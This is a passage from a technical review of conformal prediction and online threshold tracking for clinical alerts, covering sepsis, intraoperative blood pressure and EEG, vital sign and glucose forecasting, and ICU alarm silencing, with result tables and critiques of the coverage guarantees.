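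If each outcome has its own threshold, the risk of low sensitivity for sepsis depends on the number of septic patients in the calibration set. With 50 septic patients, the chance that true sensitivity is below 85% is about 11%. With 200, a year's cases in the example hospital above, it is about 1.5%. A hospital that calibrates on a few weeks of data would run a real risk of low sensitivity, even if those weeks contain tens of thousands of prediction windows.

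The critique applies much less to the studies above. CPMORS had about 550 deaths in its calibration set, so coverage among patients who die has a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. COMPOSER makes no coverage claim that a small sample could undermine.

Hospitals can also protect themselves by choosing a more cautious threshold. With 200 septic calibration patients, the usual method takes the 181st smallest nonconformity score. Taking the 188th instead gives a 95% chance that true sensitivity is at least 90%, but it raises average sensitivity to 93.5% and so causes more false alarms. This guarantee requires at least 29 septic calibration patients, because with fewer, even the largest score is not cautious enough. Kladny and colleagues acknowledge that guarantees for a single calibration set exist, but consider them useful only when the set is very large. They also exempt several related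 methods that build in this kind of protection.

Quantile tracking avoids the objection differently, because its guarantee doesn't depend on a calibration set and it corrects a badly chosen starting threshold. But the correction is slow. After 200 septic cases, the tracker is guaranteed only to be within 10.5 points of the target, while a fixed threshold calibrated on 200 cases is typically within about two points if the data are stable. A hospital with stable data and a year of confirmed cases would do better to calibrate once. The tracker is safer when the data drift, as in the move from San Diego to Emory's emergency departments.

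## How has online tracking performed on vital signs and other bedside signals?

Vital signs suit quantile tracking better than sepsis does because the outcome is a number that arrives within seconds or minutes and doesn't depend on whether a doctor ordered a culture. Each patient also provides many outcomes. A three-hour operation contains 360 half-minute steps, while the example hospital confirms only 200 septic cases a year.

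### An online tracker in the operating theatre

*Disentangling Monitor Hardware Artifacts and Smoothing Lag for Shift-Robust Intraoperative EEG* (Jia, 2026) used recordings of 5,439 procedures from four public collections. The online tracker's results come from two groups of patients the model had not seen, 525 with intravenous anaesthesia and 1,048 with inhaled anaesthetics.

Every 30 seconds, the model predicts mean arterial pressure and the suppression ratio for the next 30 seconds. The suppression ratio is the share of time in which the brain's electrical activity is almost flat. Low pressure and high suppression are dangerous, so the method gives a lower bound for pressure and an upper bound for suppression. A reading beyond its bound is a miss, and the target miss rate is 5%.

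The lower bound for pressure is the prediction minus q times an estimate of the prediction's uncertainty, where q is the threshold. If the prediction is 75 mmHg, the uncertainty is 5 mmHg and q is 2, the bound is 65 mmHg. The tracker adjusts q during each operation:

1. Start from a fixed threshold, calibrated on other patients, for the patient's age group and type of pressure monitor.
2. Wait 30 seconds for a pressure outcome, or 60 seconds for brain activity.
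3. Raise the threshold by 0.95η after a miss and lower it by 0.05η after a covered outcome. If there is no new reading, leave it alone.
4. Add a small correction based on the total number of misses so far.

Jia sets η to 0.16 times the spread of the calibration scores. If that spread is 1 and the uncertainty is 5 mmHg, a miss moves the next bound down by 0.76 mmHg and a covered outcome moves it up by 0.04 mmHg. The correction in step 4 is the integral part of PID control, but unlike the original version, it levels off (at 0.5 mmHg in this example).

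Jia also stops the stored threshold from falling below zero. This floor can only leave the threshold higher than the ordinary update would, unlike an upper cap, which can ruin coverage. The usual limit on excess misses therefore still applies, though the miss rate may end up below the target.

Step 3 matters most for patients whose blood pressure is measured with an inflatable cuff. Their monitors send a value every two seconds, but 98.85% of these values repeated the previous one, and the cuff typically inflated about every two and a half minutes. In half-minute steps, roughly four in five outcomes would be repeats. A tracker that counted and covered all these repeats could miss a quarter of the real readings and still meet the 5% target for misses.

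### How close it came to 5%

The thresholds came from the steady middle phase of 315 other operations. The table shows how the pressure bounds performed in new patients, including during the start and end of anaesthesia, when pressure changes fastest. Each cell gives the miss rate and the average distance between prediction and bound. Older patients are those aged 65 or over. Sixty-five of these older patients had cuff monitoring.

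| Method | All patients, whole operation | Older cuff patients, steady phase | Older cuff patients, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | 5.11% / 8.44 mmHg | 6.81% / 9.85 mmHg | 9.91% / 14.48 mmHg |
| Fixed, by age and monitor | 4.34% / 9.02 mmHg | 5.27% / 10.75 mmHg | 7.43% / 15.81 mmHg |
| Fixed, overlapping groups | 4.34% / 9.06 mmHg | 4.49% / 11.35 mmHg | 7.05% / 16.69 mmHg |
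| Fixed, group-weighted | 1.40% / 13.44 mmHg | 1.58% / 16.39 mmHg | 2.99% / 24.06 mmHg |
| Online tracker | 4.95% / 8.87 mmHg | 5.13% / 11.20 mmHg | 7.62% / 16.35 mmHg |

The tracker's overall miss rate of 4.95% is very close to the target, but a single fixed threshold achieved 5.11%, so the overall rate is weak evidence that online updating helps.

The tracker made more difference to the worst-served patients. Jia measures this with the 90th percentile of patient risk, the miss rate that nine patients in ten do not exceed. Among older cuff patients over the whole operation, it was 8.61% with the tracker, down from 12.75%. (Jia doesn't name the method behind the higher figure, but it is probably the single fixed threshold.)

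That improvement amounts to about one reading per patient. Jia's audit of cuff recordings found an average of 31 real readings per recording. If every patient had 31 readings and a true miss rate of 5%, the 90th percentile would be three misses, or 9.7%, by chance alone. The tracker therefore seems to have removed most of the excess that was not due to chance, though the estimate is rough with so few readings.

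The second row of the table is a fairer test because the tracker starts from those thresholds. Over the whole operation, updating them online lowered the 90th percentile for all patients from 8.26% to 7.55% and slightly tightened the bounds. For older cuff patients in the steady phase, it fell from 11.23% to 9.09%. At the start and end of anaesthesia, it stayed at 15.33%, and the average miss rate was no better than with the starting thresholds. This is probably because a cuff gives only about six readings in the first 15 minutes, so the tracker has little data to learn from when the pressure is changing most.

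### The price of a safer fixed bound

The group-weighted method gives more weight to calibration patients who resemble the new ones. It computes one threshold for the patient's age group and another for the type of monitor, then uses the larger. It uses no feedback from the current operation. In the study of intravenous anaesthesia, its miss rate was at most 4.38% in all 70 combinations of outcome, phase and patient group, while the tracker's exceeded 5% in several.

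The drawback of group weighting is that its bounds sit about 50% further from the prediction than the tracker's. At the average distances, a patient with a predicted pressure of 75 mmHg would have a lower bound of 66 mmHg from the tracker and 62 mmHg from the group-weighted method. Jia counts pressure below 65 mmHg as dangerous, so only the group-weighted bound would signal a possible problem. Many such signals would be unnecessary, since the group-weighted method missed 1.40% of readings when the user had accepted 5%.

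Jia suggests showing the group-weighted bound at the start of anaesthesia and the online tracker's bound during long steady phases. The overlapping-groups method is a strong alternative to both. It fits one threshold formula with adjustments for age and monitor, so the groups share calibration data. For older patients monitored with a cuff, it had a lower miss rate than the online tracker in both phases, and its bounds were at most 0.34 mmHg wider.

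Jia found the same pattern when applying the model, without retraining, to inhaled instead of intravenous anaesthetics. With one fixed threshold, the miss rate among older cuff patients was 7.37%. The tracker reduced it to 5.35% and the overlapping-groups method to 4.44%. Average interval width across all patients again differed by about 0.3 mmHg.

For brain activity, the tracker lowered the miss rate among older patients with an arterial line, a pressure sensor inside an artery. Compared with one fixed threshold, it cut the rate from 8.20% to 4.07% in the steady phase and from 9.59% to 5.56% at the start of anaesthesia. The monitor averages suppression over the past 63 seconds, which makes this outcome easier to predict. When the model predicts the next 30 seconds, at least about half of the period covered by each reading has already passed.

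Jia tested the tracker retrospectively by replaying stored recordings as if they were live, and no anaesthetist saw the bounds. Both large collections come from one hospital in South Korea, and the recordings don't include the times of incisions, blood loss or injections of drugs that raise blood pressure. In live use, an anaesthetist might treat a patient because the bound was low. The recorded pressure would still be the true pressure, which is an advantage over sepsis labels, but the tracker would learn from treated patients, as a sepsis tracker would.

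### Coverage for each patient's own series

Jia's tracker restarts with every patient. In *Conformal Prediction with Temporal Quantile Adjustments*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2022) developed two methods for collections of short series, one of which also restarts with every patient. They distinguish coverage across patients at one moment from coverage over time for one patient. A method can cover 90% of patients at every moment and still miss the same 10% every time.

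Both methods compare a patient with calibration patients at the same step and change which quantile of their errors sets the interval.

The first, TQA-E, adjusts its intervals online using the patient's own misses. It is adaptive conformal inference with a small change to the rule for very high error levels. The second, TQA-B, also adjusts the interval at every step, but it uses the size of the patient's past errors instead of misses. It ranks the patient's recent errors among those of the calibration patients, giving each error 80% of the weight of the one after it. At a 90% target, a patient whose errors rank at the 95th percentile gets an interval based on roughly the 95% quantile, and one with the smallest errors gets roughly the 89% quantile. These adjustments average zero across patients. With 100 calibration patients, coverage across patients falls by only about 1.2 percentage points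 even if the ranking predicts future errors as badly as possible.

Lin and colleagues tested both methods on white blood cell counts from intensive care and on brain-wave recordings made after people saw an image. The table gives average coverage over the last 20 steps for all series and for the worst-covered tenth, against a 90% target.

| Method | Updated from misses? | White cell counts | Brain waves |
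|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | no | 90.1% / 62.2% | 89.9% / 64.1% |
| TQA-B | no | 91.3% / 71.6% | 90.7% / 71.0% |
| TQA-E | yes | 91.2% / 80.7% | 90.6% / 79.0% |

Some series have low coverage by chance, so coverage for the worst tenth of series shouldn't be compared with 90%. If each outcome independently had a 90% chance of being covered, the worst tenth would average about 77% over 20 steps. Split conformal prediction falls 13 to 15 points below 77%, and TQA-B closes roughly half of that gap or more with almost no increase in interval width.

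TQA-E does better than 77% because a run of misses makes the next intervals wider, sometimes infinitely wide. Lin and colleagues counted each infinite interval as twice the widest finite one. With that rule, TQA-E's average width, adjusted for coverage, was 21% above that of split conformal prediction. Infinite intervals also allow TQA-E to guarantee long-run coverage for every series. If one patient's errors are larger than those of all the calibration patients, no finite quantile of the calibration errors will cover them.

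The stated learning rate for TQA-E, 0.005, is hard to reconcile with these results. At that rate, with 100 calibration patients, it would take at least 20 misses to make an interval infinite, and the white cell series have only 30 steps. The experiments probably used a larger rate, so a hospital shouldn't copy the stated rate for short stays.

*Conformal Predictions for Longitudinal Data* (2023), a later paper, also aims for both kinds of coverage but does not remove the difficulty. Its guarantee across patients holds only once the series are long enough, whereas Lin and colleagues' guarantee holds at every step.

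### Forecasts that still use fixed calibration

Most conformal studies of bedside signals set their thresholds in advance, even where feedback would be easy to obtain. In *Towards Trustworthy Vital Sign Forecasting*, Wang, Henderson and colleagues (2025) predicted heart rate, blood pressure and other vital signs up to three minutes ahead on one dataset and up to three hours ahead on another. Their intervals vary from patient to patient, but they keep the calibration data fixed and do not update thresholds as outcomes arrive.

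One method uses a second neural network to reconstruct the forecasting model's inputs. If the reconstruction is poor, the patient is probably unlike those in the training data. The method then sets the width of the interval using past errors on similarly unfamiliar cases. One version looks up the nearest cases, and the other fits a Gaussian copula, which models how the reconstruction and prediction errors vary together.

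The nearest-case version did best on the minute-by-minute data and the copula did best on the hourly data, according to a score that combines coverage, width and the size of the misses. Wang and colleagues present these results as rescaled penalties, which rank the methods but don't show how close any of them came to the 95% target. The minute-by-minute calibration set has 8,765 examples, but it is less informative than that number suggests because the examples come from about six people. Only 57 patients had all six vital signs, and a tenth of them went into calibration. A tracker could correct a badly chosen width within the first hour or so of a new patient's stay, because the outcome of each one-minute forecast is soon known.

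*Conformal prediction quantifies wearable cuffless blood pressure with certainty* also uses a fixed calibration set. Online updating would be harder there, because a cuffless device's estimates can be checked reliably only when someone takes a reference reading.

Continuous glucose monitors are a better candidate for online tracking because they measure at a fixed rate, as *Uncertainty quantification in neural network-based glucose prediction for diabetes* (2026) notes, and people wear them for much longer than a typical hospital stay. But conformal glucose forecasters have also tended to use fixed calibration, so the case for online tracking is still based on calculation rather than test results.

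Suppose a glucose monitor gives a reading every five minutes, the model predicts 30 minutes ahead, and errors never exceed 300 mg/dL. With a learning rate of 3 mg/dL and five further predictions before each outcome arrives, the bound for delayed feedback allows up to 106 more misses than the target. Over two weeks, or 4,032 readings, one person's miss rate could therefore exceed the target by up to 2.6 percentage points. As with sepsis, a tracker could meet its overall target and still miss every reading below 70 mg/dL, the usual cut-off for hypoglycaemia, if such readings are rare.

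### Silencing false alarms with a fixed policy

In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) choose a policy in advance and test whether it is safe enough, which is the opposite of online tracking. Their system keeps an alarm, silences it or refers it for review. They used 5,037 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm, and experts had judged 71% of them false.

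The method tries 59 possible thresholds on calibration data. For each one, it calculates an upper limit on the true share of silenced alarms that are genuine. Among the thresholds with a limit of at most 5%, it picks the one that silences the most false alarms. Trying more thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so the test becomes stricter as thresholds are added. If none of the silenced alarms are genuine, a threshold tested alone needs 59 silenced alarms to pass. It needs 138 when there are 59 candidates and 191 when there are 885.

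On 482 test alarms, the chosen policies silenced 74.8% of the false ones and 1.5% of the genuine ones, averaged over three training runs. In the worst run, three of the 137 genuine alarms were silenced.

The 5% guarantee limits the share of silenced alarms that are genuine. A patient with a dangerous rhythm would care about the share of genuine alarms that the system silences, which the guarantee does not limit. Under a looser 10% limit in the same study, about 7% of the silenced alarms were genuine, but they made up 16% of all genuine alarms.

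The guarantee also assumes that alarms are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Alarms from the same recording are not independent, and the method doesn't correct a policy if the monitors or patients change. The guarantee doesn't apply to each subgroup separately. In repeated tests on the full collection, 7.5% of silenced alarms were genuine when the recording had no usable pulse signal, compared with 2.9% when all the signals were present.

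A tracker could respond to such changes, but it would need labels showing which silenced alarms were genuine. In this dataset, at least two experts labelled each alarm. A hospital could have experts review a random sample of silenced alarms, but those labels would be few and slow to arrive, as they are for sepsis.
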